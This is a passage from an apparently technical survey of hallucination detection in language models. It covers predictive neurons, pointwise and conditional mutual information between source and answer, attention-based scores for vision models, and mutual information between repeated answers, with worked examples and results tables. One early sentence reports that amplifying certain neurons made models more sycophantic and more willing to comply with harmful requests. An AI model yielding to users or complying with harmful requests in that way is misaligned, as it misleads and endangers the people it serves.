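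The same study found that other neurons could often take the place of the selected ones. Across three Gemma selections, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the regression left out. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and small changes in the data can reverse the choice. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, the overlap (the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set) averaged 0.45 to 0.69. They didn't test random neurons as detectors, so their results support the idea that the neurons are redundant but don't show how many random neurons a detector would need.

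Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, also found only moderate stability, with an average overlap of 0.467 between the neurons selected with different random seeds. They trained detectors in six domains, from trivia to finding vulnerabilities in code. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the training domain but 0.563 in a different one. Gao and colleagues had found better transfer from trivia to biomedical questions, but both tasks ask for short factual answers.

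The findings on detection are compatible because a few neurons can contain much of the available information about errors while many other neurons contain the same information. Given one good set of neurons, the conditional mutual information between a second set and the label may be close to zero, even if the second set would have worked just as well alone.

Neurons that predict hallucinations do not necessarily cause them. When Gao and colleagues amplified the H-neurons, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a user's objections and comply with harmful requests. The evidence that these neurons cause factual errors is weaker. Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the selected neurons and found no significant change in the hallucination rate. Vankadaru and colleagues found no significant effect in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset,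 although some of their tests had few hallucinated examples. Cavus and colleagues found a significant effect, but switching the neurons off lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, when it should have raised accuracy if the neurons cause errors. Switching off random neurons from the same layers gave an accuracy of 48.2%.

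## Mutual information between the source and the answer

Mutual information between the source and the answer can be measured without labelled answers, unlike the mutual information used to rank features, where the error label is one of the two variables. The source may be a document, a question or an image, and the score measures how much the answer depends on it. If an answer would have been just as probable without the source, the model probably drew on something else, such as its memory or its own earlier words.

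### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information compares the probability of a single token with and without the source. For a token y, a source s and the text so far c, it is

PMI = log₂ [ p(y | c, s) / p(y | c) ]

Suppose a model gives a token a probability of 0.6 when it has the source. If the probability without the source is 0.5, the token gains log₂(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.26 bits. If the probability without the source is 0.01, it gains 5.9 bits. The model is equally confident in both cases, but the token depends far more on the source in the second. The value can also be negative, as when a token has a probability of 0.1 with the source and 0.4 without it, which gives −2 bits. This can happen when the model contradicts the source.

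Mutual information is the average of this quantity. Suppose that two articles are equally likely, one naming Jon Fosse as the prizewinner and the other naming Annie Ernaux, and that the model always gives the name in the article. Without an article, it gives each name a probability of 0.5. Either article raises the probability of the name it contains from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 1 bit, so the mutual information between article and name is 1 bit.

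The values for successive tokens add up to the value for the whole answer, but they are very uneven. In the earlier Nobel example, the model gave "Jon" a probability of 0.11 without a source. If an article naming Fosse raises this to 0.9, "Jon" gains 3.0 bits. "Fosse" then gains almost nothing, because it is nearly certain to follow "Jon" with or without the article. A low value for a single token is therefore weak evidence that the source doesn't support that token.

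The probability without the source is harder to obtain than the probability with it, because it is an average over every source the model might have received. Researchers usually approximate it by deleting the document from the prompt, training a separate language model that never sees the document, or averaging over a sample of other sources.

### Summaries and the entropy threshold

An early application was to steer a model as it wrote. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (*Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, 2022) suggested that when a summarizer is uncertain, it falls back on words that were common in its training data, regardless of the article's content. They worked with XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Their two models were BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned on XSum, and a transformer trained only on XSum.

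They first checked whether uncertainty rises where a hallucination begins, using 500 reference summaries in which annotators had marked the words that the article didn't support. In one model, the average entropy was 4.20 at the first token of a hallucinated span and 3.69 at supported tokens. In the other, it was 3.11 and 2.39. The paper's main text and appendix disagree about which model had which figures, but entropy was higher at the start of a hallucinated span in both models. At later hallucinated tokens, it was only 3.74 and 2.45, close to the level at supported tokens. Snel and Oh later found a similar pattern in larger models. However, people had written the summaries in the 2022 study, so the entropies measure the models' uncertainty at unsupported words that the models hadn't generated themselves.

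The decoding rule uses this rise in entropy as a switch. While the entropy is below a threshold τ, the model scores each candidate token by log p(y | c, s), as usual. At or above the threshold, the score becomes

log p(y | c, s) − λ log p(y | c)

With λ = 1, this score is pointwise mutual information. The best settings for the model trained only on XSum were τ = 3.56 and λ = 0.13, so the correction was mild. Suppose one candidate has a probability of 0.30 both with and without the article, and another has 0.25 with it and 0.01 without it. Ordinary decoding ranks the first higher. With the correction, the scores are −1.05 and −0.78 in natural logarithms, so the second ranks higher.

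Correcting every token lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference summary, by 3.13%, while using the threshold to correct only uncertain tokens lowered it by 0.977%. In the model trained only on XSum, the correction reduced the score of hallucinated tokens by 0.50 on average and that of supported tokens by 0.35. In BART, it reduced both scores by 0.07, but it reduced the score of the first token of a hallucination by 0.13.

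It is unclear whether the new summaries were more faithful. One automatic measure of factuality rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for the first model and from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART. Another fell from 0.221 to 0.193 for the first model and from 0.232 to 0.227 for BART. van der Poel and colleagues give more weight to the first measure because its developers trained it for XSum, but nobody read the summaries to check their faithfulness.

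### Scoring finished answers

The same ratio can score text that already exists. Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, applied it to replies in conversations about a document. They kept the dialogue in both conditions and removed only the document:

score = log [ p(reply | document, dialogue) / p(reply | dialogue) ]

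Keeping the dialogue matters because a reply such as "Yes, it's a comedy" means little without the question. On BEGIN, a set of 11,059 replies that people had checked against documents, the score had an AUROC of 0.907 with the dialogue and 0.861 without it. Word overlap between reply and document had an AUROC of 0.804. The probabilities came from a separate model with 560 million parameters, and larger models did no better.

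Despite the score's high AUROC, 39% of the replies it accepted at the cutoff Nandwani and colleagues chose were not fully supported. It accepted 82% of the fully supported replies. The researchers also grouped vague replies, which make no particular claim, with unsupported ones, although BEGIN labels the two separately. Some of the 0.907 may therefore reflect how well the score separates informative replies from vague ones.

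Nandwani and colleagues also used the score to generate replies, but when they chose every token by pointwise mutual information alone, the output wasn't proper English. A token whose probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001 gains 6.6 bits, more than the token that rose from 0.01 to 0.6, but it is still a terrible choice. The score measures dependence on the source, so a model has to combine it with ordinary probability when writing.

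A single score for a long answer can't show which sentence is wrong. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) averaged the difference in log-probability over each sentence and flagged sentences with low averages. The main test used 600 RAGTruth answers with 4,191 sentences, 534 of which contained marked hallucinations. Six outside models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, supplied the probabilities. The AUROC ranged from 0.717 to 0.745, compared with 0.597 to 0.666 for perplexity. Most of the signal was therefore available from a very small model.

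The table shows AUROCs for single sentences, using probabilities from the 14-billion-parameter model. TofuEval contains meeting summaries, and RAGBench contains short answers to questions.

| Score | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference averaged over the sentence | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Difference averaged over the whole answer | 0.690 | 0.668 | 0.535 |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
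| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

Scoring each sentence separately helped on all three datasets, but the judging model was more accurate on each of them. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probability difference took about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation and had an AUROC of 0.717 on RAGTruth. Adding Bouke's features to the judge's verdict didn't improve it, so the features are most useful where a judge would take too much computation.

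Bouke also removed the source one passage at a time. For each sentence, the passage whose removal lowered the sentence's probability most may be the one that supports it. Three annotators checked 120 supported sentences and found that this passage fully or partly supported 82.5% of them. A reader checking a sentence can therefore start with that passage, but the method also returns a passage for unsupported sentences, which the test didn't cover.

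Long answers create another difficulty, because information from the source can reach a token through earlier parts of the answer. Suppose a report gives a company's revenue as 2.1 billion dollars, and the model copies the figure into its first sentence. When the model repeats the figure later, it can copy it from that sentence. Removing the report then barely changes the probability of the second mention, so that mention looks unsupported.

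Furumai and colleagues corrected for this in their comparison of hidden states with and without the documents. For each token, they averaged the changes in the earlier answer tokens' hidden states, weighted by the current token's attention to each, and subtracted the result from the token's own change. A small trained network takes both the original change and the remainder as input. On RAGTruth, with hidden states from Qwen3-8B, adding the remainder raised the token-level AUROC from 0.907 to 0.916. Smoothing the scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to get the same label raised it to 0.937. Unlike the simple probability ratio, this method needs token-level labels for training.

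### The image and the next object

Vision-language models often mention objects that aren't in the picture. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this often happens because the model has stopped using the image and is continuing from its own description. For instance, after writing about a table and cups, it may add a bottle because bottles often appear in such descriptions.

They express this as conditional mutual information. Let V be the image, Y the next token, and c the instruction together with the description so far:

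I(V; Y | c) = H(Y | c) − H(Y | c, V)

If the value is low where the model names an object, the image had little influence on the choice. The second term is simply the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. The first requires a distribution without the image, which Hoang-Xuan and colleagues estimated as follows:

1. For each kind of object in the dataset, pick a random image that contains it. This gives 80 reference images for the MSCOCO dataset and 20 for Pascal VOC.
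2. Keep the instruction and the description so far, but replace the original image with each reference image in turn.
3. Average the resulting next-token distributions.

They then compared the averaged distribution with the original in three ways. The first was the difference in entropy, as in the formula, and the second was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the third, they took only the token for the object the model named and subtracted its average logit over the reference images from its logit with the original image. In all three, a smaller change meant a higher risk of hallucination.

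The entropy difference can be zero even when an image reverses the model's prediction. Suppose the averaged distribution gives "chair" 0.9 and "table" 0.1, and the actual image swaps these probabilities. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the difference is zero, but the divergence is 2.54 bits and the pointwise value for "table" is 3.17 bits. Entropy differences give the right mutual information when averaged over many images, but a detector has to judge one image at a time. The divergence also averages to mutual information if it is taken from the distribution with the image to the one without it. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues used the opposite order, so their measure of change is related to mutual information but doesn't estimate it exactly.

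All three comparisons need an extra run of the model for every reference image. The Prelim Attention Score avoids this by using attention weights, which the model computes anyway. "Prelim" refers to the tokens of the description so far. When the model processes a token, each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the available tokens. The score adds up the weight that falls on the prelim tokens and averages it over the heads of one layer, by default the first:

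score = (1/H) Σ_heads Σ_prelim tokens attention weight

Here H is the number of heads. The score is a proxy for low mutual information for two reasons. First, information passes between token positions only through attention, so the image can affect the object token only that way. Second, the attention weights sum to 1, so more weight on the description leaves less for the image and the instruction. But a weight doesn't show how the model uses the information it receives, so the score measures dependence only indirectly and isn't in bits.

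The models wrote detailed descriptions of about 5,000 images from each dataset. Any object a model mentioned that was missing from the dataset's list for that image counted as a hallucination. The table gives each model's AUROC on MSCOCO and its average over both datasets.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra | Average, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy difference | 0.717 | 0.840 | 0.649 | 0.745 |
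| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.738 | 0.865 | 0.731 | 0.802 |
| Logit difference | 0.766 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Prelim Attention Score | 0.842 | 0.856 | 0.845 | 0.850 |

The attention score had the highest average, although the logit difference did better for MiniGPT-4. Of the three scores that compare outputs, the one that uses only the chosen token did best, and it is also the closest to pointwise mutual information. Bouke found something similar for text, where the change in the written tokens' probabilities had an AUROC of 0.745, while two measures of change in the whole distribution had 0.65 and 0.61. Much of the change in a distribution is in the probabilities of words the model didn't write, and may have little to do with the word it did write.

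It is less certain that the attention score works by detecting neglect of the image. In the first layer, attention to the prelim tokens had an average AUROC of 0.848 on MSCOCO, but attention to the instruction had 0.847 and attention to the image had 0.821. For LLaVA, the prelim and image scores were almost identical, at 0.842 and 0.841. The weights are correlated because they share a fixed total, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. The number of prelim tokens also grows as the model writes, so the score may partly reflect how far into the description an object appears. If later objects are more often wrong, position alone could explain some of the result, and the main comparison doesn't include a detector based on position.

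*Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026), a news report on the research at Los Alamos National Laboratory, mentions medical imaging, engineering diagrams and remote sensing as possible uses. The published tests covered everyday photographs and only whether an object was present. They did not cover wrong colours or positions, or answers to specific questions about an image.

### Hidden states of the prompt and the answer

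HIDE, a detector introduced by Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *HIDE and Seek*, looks for dependence between the hidden states of the prompt and those of the answer. It needs one generated answer and no training:

1. Generate the answer and record the hidden states of all prompt and answer tokens at the middle layer.
2. Use a keyword extractor to choose up to 20 tokens from the prompt and the same number, n, from the answer. A short answer limits n.
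3. Measure the similarity of every two chosen prompt tokens with a kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 for identical hidden states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Do the same for the answer tokens.
4. Combine the two tables of similarities into a score, and flag the answer if the score is low.

The score is adapted from the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which measures whether samples that are similar in one variable also tend to be similar in another. For example, height and weight are dependent if people of similar height tend to have similar weights. The criterion can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. With a suitable kernel, its true value is zero only if the variables are independent, which is also when mutual information is zero.

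Unlike mutual information, the criterion isn't measured in bits, and its size depends on the kernel. It also doesn't follow the chain rule, so one can't divide it into the contributions of separate variables. Its advantage is that it doesn't require estimating a probability distribution over vectors with thousands of coordinates.

The criterion needs pairs of observations, such as the height and weight of the same person. HIDE chooses prompt and answer tokens separately, so nothing connects the third prompt token to the third answer token, and the theory's guarantee about independence doesn't apply to HIDE.

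The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3-8B, using labels based on similarity to a reference answer. Lexical similarity and EigenScore each compare five generated answers.

| Method | RACE | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIDE | 0.698 | 0.769 | 0.790 | 0.657 |
| Perplexity | 0.508 | 0.451 | 0.482 | 0.382 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.661 | 0.640 | 0.652 | 0.771 |
| EigenScore | 0.542 | 0.666 | 0.644 | 0.811 |

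HIDE leads on three datasets and takes about half the time of the methods that need five answers. But its formula allows a simpler explanation than dependence on the prompt. Let K and L be the two tables of similarities with zeros on their diagonals, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of their rows. The score is

(1/n²) [ Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σᵢ kᵢ)(Σᵢ lᵢ)/n² − (2/n) Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ ]

If γ is so small that every similarity is close to 1, this reduces to (n − 1)/n², which is 0 for one token, 0.25 for two, 0.12 for seven and 0.05 for twenty. The score then depends only on how many tokens the method selected, which for short answers is the length of the answer.

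The published results fit this explanation closely. Chatterjee and colleagues also tried a standard estimator of the criterion on Llama-3-8B's answers to SQuAD and Natural Questions, and its highest value was 2.74 × 10⁻¹¹, as expected if all the similarities were almost equal. They fitted a separate cutoff for each of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and all 24 match, to two decimals, values that (n − 1)/n² takes for 4 to 11 tokens. None falls on a value the formula skips, such as 0.13, 0.15 or 0.17. The choice of layer also made almost no difference, which would be surprising if the score depended on what the hidden states contain.

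At the average cutoff of 0.12, HIDE would flag answers of one token and answers of more than seven. This can produce a good AUROC because the references are mostly short, so a long reply is likely to count as wrong even if it contains the right answer. Flagging one-token answers also explains the weak result on TriviaQA. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the model was asked about the setting of *Captain Corelli's Mandolin* and correctly answered with the single token "Greece", but the score was zero, the strongest possible sign of hallucination. They recommend using perplexity for such answers. More fundamentally, the tests provide little evidence about dependence between hidden states, because answer length could produce much the same results.

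### Usable information at every layer

A model can also invent an answer because the document doesn't contain one. Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, try to recognise such questions from how much the document helps the model predict the question. Their score adds up the usable information that the document provides at each layer:

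1. Run the model on the document followed by the question.
2. Use the logit lens to get next-token distributions from the hidden states at each layer.
3. Record the probability of each token of the question, take −log₂ of it and average over the question. This gives H(question | document) for that layer.
4. Repeat the procedure with the question alone to get H(question).
5. Subtract the first result from the second at each layer, and add up the differences.

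If a question token has a probability of 0.2 with the document and 0.05 without it at some layer, it contributes 2 bits to that layer's total before averaging. Each layer's value is therefore the average pointwise mutual information between the document and the question's tokens. Because the calculation doesn't use the answer, the score can suggest that a question is risky but can't distinguish a correct answer to that question from a wrong one.

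Kim and colleagues tested the score on CoQA, QuAC and CondaQA, three sets of questions about short texts, using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The score separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than token entropy, semantic entropy and the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true. It added only 1% to 16% to the computation of a single run, because the second run contains just the question.

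The score depends heavily on the instruction that the researchers add to the question. In one example, a story about a fish named Asta answers "What was the name of the fish?" but not "Were they excited?" Without an instruction, the scores were −6.8 and −7.7. With the instruction "Is this answerable?", they were 0.2 and −0.4. The answerable question scored higher both times, but the instruction changed the scores far more than answerability did, so each instruction needs its own cutoff. The score is summed over the layers and, unlike true mutual information, can be negative. A negative score means that the story made the question's words harder to predict overall.

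Averages over 100 QuAC examples show how small the separation can be:

| Instruction | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Is this question answerable? | 0.322 | 0.321 |
| Can you give the correct answer? | 0.180 | 0.117 |
| Did your family like cappuccino? | 0.180 | 0.155 |
| Do you like your answer? | 0.161 | −0.023 |

The most relevant instruction barely separated the averages, while an odd instruction about liking the answer separated them most. With another instruction, "Are you certain about the answer?", the order of the averages depended on the model's reply. Unanswerable questions that the model correctly declined averaged 0.509, compared with 0.467 for answerable questions that it answered correctly. Wrong replies averaged 0.019 and −0.058. In that test, the score distinguished right from wrong replies more clearly than answerable from unanswerable questions.

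Kim and colleagues also argue that all the layers are necessary. In a separate test on SQuAD without an instruction, the sum over layers classified 74.8% of cases correctly. An earlier method classified 51.8% correctly using the last layer and 26.1% using the first. If there were only two possible verdicts, reversing the first layer's verdicts would have given about 74%, so the 26.1% doesn't show that the layer lacks information. On Natural Questions, the sum scored 55.9% and the last layer 55.2%. Summing the layers is a reasonable way to avoid choosing one, but these results don't establish that a single well-chosen layer would do worse.

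### False sources and facts from memory

An answer that copies a document depends on it just as strongly when the document is wrong. Suppose an article falsely reports that Annie Ernaux won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and it raises the probability of "Annie" from 0.04 to 0.9. The token gains 4.5 bits, more than "Jon" gained from the correct article, but the answer is false, though faithful to the article. Bouke points out that the sentence-level score doesn't flag such errors, and suggests showing readers the passage so that they can judge the source as well.

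The opposite problem arises when the model can already answer correctly without the document. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 as the capital of France without a document and 0.98 with one, the document adds about 0.01 bits. A detector that flags low dependence would flag this answer even though it is true and the document supports it. This is Bouke's main explanation for the AUROC of only 0.603 on RAGBench, where a model may be able to answer many of the questions without the documents. Truncating long documents may also have contributed.

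If the document doesn't mention the capital, "Paris" is true but unsupported. Nandwani and colleagues distinguish such replies from false ones, but their score is low for both. Furumai and colleagues note that a company may want to flag answers drawn from the model's memory if its support assistant must answer only from approved documents. In an open-ended assistant, the same rule would flag useful and correct information.

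Dependence on a source can also be misleading when the source doesn't support the claim. A document about a company's revenue makes words such as "profit" and "analysts" more probable, including in a sentence that misreports what the analysts expected. Bouke lists this as a way for unsupported sentences to escape detection. The score measures the document's influence on the words, but that influence may come from the document's topic rather than from any statement in it.

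## Mutual information between repeated answers

A detector without a source document can still measure the mutual information between a model's answers to the same question. A high value suggests a hallucination. Researchers adopted this measure because ordinary confidence scores can be low for two different reasons.

### Several right answers, or no knowledge

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two medical questions. Asking which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack has one correct answer, insulin, while asking which drug treats type 2 diabetes has several plausible answers, including metformin and sulfonylureas. A model that spreads its probability over several answers lacks knowledge in the first case and may be well informed in the second. Uncertainty from missing knowledge is called epistemic, and uncertainty from a question having several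 answers is called aleatoric.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models' answers to 539 questions, each written in three versions. One version had a single right answer, one accepted any of several, and one left out details that the model would have to ask for. The researchers rated each score by how much accuracy improved when they discarded the most uncertain answers. On their scale, 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is a perfect ranking. Every score did worse when several answers were right. Semantic entropy, which measures the spread of meanings among sampled answers, fell from 0.589 to 0.429, and confidence that the models stated themselves fell from 0.611 to 0.262. None of the 16 scores used mutual information, so the test doesn't show whether mutual information solves this problem.

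### Splitting the entropy

The standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty imagines many networks that all fit the training data. Let Y be the answer and Θ the parameters of a network picked at random:

H(Y) = H(Y | Θ) + I(Y; Θ)

The total entropy, H(Y), is the entropy of the networks' average prediction. The expected conditional entropy, H(Y | Θ), is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The mutual information between output and parameters is the difference, H(Y) − H(Y | Θ), and it is high when the networks disagree. Researchers interpret the conditional entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

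Suppose one network gives a probability of 0.95 that Jon Fosse won the Nobel and 0.05 that Haruki Murakami did, and a second network reverses these numbers. The average prediction is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the mutual information is the difference, 0.71 bits. If both networks gave each name 0.5, the average prediction would still have an entropy of 1 bit, but the mutual information would be zero.

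An exact calculation would require averaging over every plausible setting of the parameters. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) write in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that researchers usually use only five to ten separately trained networks because training takes so many resources. Huang and colleagues consider even that impractical for most large language models, though a less demanding method exists in which the networks share most of their weights. Another obstacle, according to Kang and colleagues, is that a language model can write a practically unlimited number of different answers, whereas a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels.

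### Iterative prompting

In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need an ensemble. In the example with two networks, an answer gives evidence about which network wrote it. If one network is picked at random and answers twice, its answers agree about 90% of the time and have 0.55 bits of mutual information. With a single language model, one can include an earlier answer in the prompt and see whether the next answer changes. The earlier answer should have little effect if the model has learned the correct answer well, but an uncertain model may use it as evidence.

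Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, set out the procedure:

1. Sample several answers to the question and record their probabilities.
2. Add one of these answers to the prompt, ask again, and record the probabilities of the answers that follow. Do this for each sampled answer.
3. Group answers with the same meaning, add up their probabilities, and rescale them to sum to 1.
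4. Multiply the probability of each first answer a by the probability of each second answer b given a. This yields a probability q(a, b) for every pair.
5. Compute the mutual information of the pairs, where q₁ and q₂ are the overall probabilities of the first and second answers:

I = Σ q(a, b) log₂ [ q(a, b) / (q₁(a) q₂(b)) ]

The table of pairs is a "pseudo-joint" distribution because the two answers come from different prompts. The estimator can add small constants to the ratio's numerator and denominator, which limits the effect of answers missing from the sample.

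Take a model that gives two answers with equal probability. If it ignores the answer it is shown, each of the four possible pairs has a probability of 0.25. That equals 0.5 × 0.5, so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is 0 bits. If the model instead repeats the answer shown 90% of the time, the two matching pairs have a probability of 0.45 each and the other two 0.05 each:

0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

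The first answer has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases, so entropy alone can't distinguish them.

### The lower bound

Let Q be the model's distribution over pairs and P the distribution that perfect knowledge would produce. The method assumes that answers drawn from P are independent once the question is fixed, so that seeing one right answer doesn't change the probabilities of the next. The divergence between the model and the truth then splits into three parts:

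D(Q ‖ P) = I(Q) + D(Q₁ ‖ P₁) + D(Q₂ ‖ P₂)

None of these can be negative, so the divergence is at least as large as the mutual information. For the model that repeats the shown answer 90% of the time, the divergence is therefore at least 0.53 bits, whatever the true distribution is. We can establish this without a labelled answer.

The guarantee works in only one direction, because a model whose answers have low mutual information can still be far from the truth. Suppose that perfect knowledge would give one name a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, but the model picks between them at random and ignores any earlier answers it is shown. Its answers then have zero mutual information, but the model is about 4.7 bits from the truth.

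The independence assumption can also fail. If a user asks for the population of Springfield without naming the state, an earlier answer about Illinois reasonably suggests which city the user means. Even where the assumption holds, a model may repeat a shown answer because training taught it to defer to the prompt. The divergence is then real, but it comes from the model's reaction to the added text, and the model's answer to the original question may be correct. Finally, the bound applies to exact probabilities, which a handful of sampled answers can only estimate.

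### Semantic entropy and what each measure can see

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, don't try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They sample ten answers and use a language model to put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. They then add up the probabilities in each group c and compute

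semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

If a service returns no probabilities, the share of answers in each group can replace them. Ten equally likely answers with different wordings have an entropy of 3.32 bits if each counts separately. If five of them name Fosse and five name Murakami, the semantic entropy is 1 bit.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulation, an error that changes arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked which protein variant the drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the right one and sometimes a wrong one. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a linear probe. The probe read only the final hidden state and had 400 training questions per dataset, so it was not a strong example of a probe.

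The table applies both measures to simple cases, in bits.

| How the model behaves | Semantic entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the one right answer | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates between two right answers, ignores the one shown | 1 | 0 |
| Alternates between right and wrong, repeats the one shown 90% of the time | 1 | 0.53 |
| Alternates between right and wrong, ignores the one shown | 1 | 0 |
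| Always gives the same wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information avoids a false alarm when a question has two right answers, but it fails to detect guesses that aren't influenced by earlier answers. It also can't exceed the entropy of either answer, so if the model repeats the same error every time, both entropy and mutual information are zero and neither detects the error. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the model was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all samples agreed.

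Both measures also depend on how answers are grouped by meaning. When a model dated the launch of a broadcaster's digital service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, Farquhar and colleagues' procedure treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", where one answer implies the other. Such differences would not affect mutual information if the model chose the level of detail at random, but they would if it copied the style of the answer it was shown.

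### Programs as answers

Sharma and David adapted both measures to code, where two programs have the same meaning if they behave identically on every input. They checked this with symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of particular values so that one run covers many inputs. They put two programs in the same group if the check found no difference within ten seconds.

The models wrote five programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks. For the 239 easy problems, the table shows the correlation between each uncertainty score and the share of tests that the top program passed. A useful score should have a strongly negative correlation.

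| Score | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | CodeGen-6B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy score, model's probabilities | −0.56 | −0.24 |
| Entropy score, all programs equally likely | −0.51 | −0.31 |
| Mutual information | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Probability of the top program | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Mutual information did clearly worse than the entropy scores. Sharma and David suggest that the problems were unambiguous, which left little aleatoric uncertainty to remove. Mutual information then loses its main advantage but still misses guesses that earlier answers don't influence.

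However, the comparison is not quite between entropy and mutual information, because Sharma and David's entropy formula adds up −log p(c) over the groups without multiplying each term by p(c). In their example, three different programs with probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001 score 7.4, although the Shannon entropy is below 0.01 bits. The score is more like a count of different programs, which may be what predicts failure.

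They also used the entropy scores to decide when to withhold a program, counting a program as correct if it passed more than 90% of its tests. After they removed some of the incorrect programs to balance the data, decisions based on the better version of the scores were right 81.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% for decisions based on the top program's probability. They report that the better version wrongly accepted only 0.01% of programs. The whole benchmark has 831 problems, so a single mistake would exceed 0.1%, and they probably meant the fraction 0.01, or 1%. They did not test mutual information for this purpose.

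### Disagreement or ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues object that mutual information measures conflict between networks, not ignorance. If a large ensemble answers a yes-or-no question and the networks' probabilities for "yes" are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a common way to represent complete ignorance, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. If half the networks are certain of "yes" and half are certain of "no", it reaches its maximum of 1 bit, even though this split rules out every probability in between. In their experiments with image classifiers, mutual information was also mostly low after training on very little data, when the classifiers performed poorly and should have shown high epistemic uncertainty.

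Tomov and colleagues supply a partial reply. When a question has one right answer, they define epistemic uncertainty as −log p(right answer). Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so a high value means that this prediction is spread out and can't give the right answer a probability close to 1. With two possible answers and 1 bit of mutual information, each answer must have a probability of 0.5, and the epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit whichever one is right. So for questions with one right answer, conflict implies ignorance. The reverse isn't true, so this reply doesn't resolve Wimmer and colleagues' example of an evenly spread ensemble.

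The reply fails when several answers are right. If each network is certain of a different right answer, mutual information is at its maximum, yet the average prediction may match the true distribution exactly. On two datasets of such questions, Tomov and colleagues found that existing uncertainty scores were close to random. But their standard was closeness to the true distribution, which is stricter than avoiding false answers. They estimated that distribution from how often facts occur together in text, which gave Elsa 67% and Anna 33% as the name of a princess in *Frozen*. A model that always answered "Elsa" would never hallucinate, but it would be far from this distribution.

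*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defends mutual information on more practical grounds, acknowledging its drawbacks but citing its success in detecting misclassified and unfamiliar inputs. Iterative prompting measures dependence between answers instead of between answers and parameters, but it has the same limitation that a low value is only weak evidence that an answer is reliable. A high value is still a reason to distrust the answer.

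### The cost in extra answers

Semantic entropy, as Farquhar and colleagues used it, requires generating ten extra answers per question and comparing their meanings. Sharma and David's version of iterative prompting generated five answers and fed each back once, for ten generations in total. A complete table of pairs needs more calculations, because n answers have n² conditional probabilities, or 25 for five answers and 100 for ten, though computing the probability of an existing answer is faster than generating a new one.

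Checking long texts requires many more sampled answers. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. With two questions per claim, that would be 900 extra answers.

Some detectors avoid sampling, including first-token confidence for short answers and routing signals in mixture-of-experts models. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, use an upper bound instead of a lower one. They prove that a model's epistemic uncertainty at a token is at most a constant times the distance between its last hidden state and the one the same model would have with an ideal prompt. Nobody knows the ideal hidden state, so they estimate the gap from three directions in the hidden states, which they associate with relying on the supplied text,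 understanding it and answering honestly. The method needs a few labelled examples, plus three dot products per answer. The bound doesn't guarantee the resulting score, because the choice of those three directions is a hypothesis.

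## How much activations add to confidence

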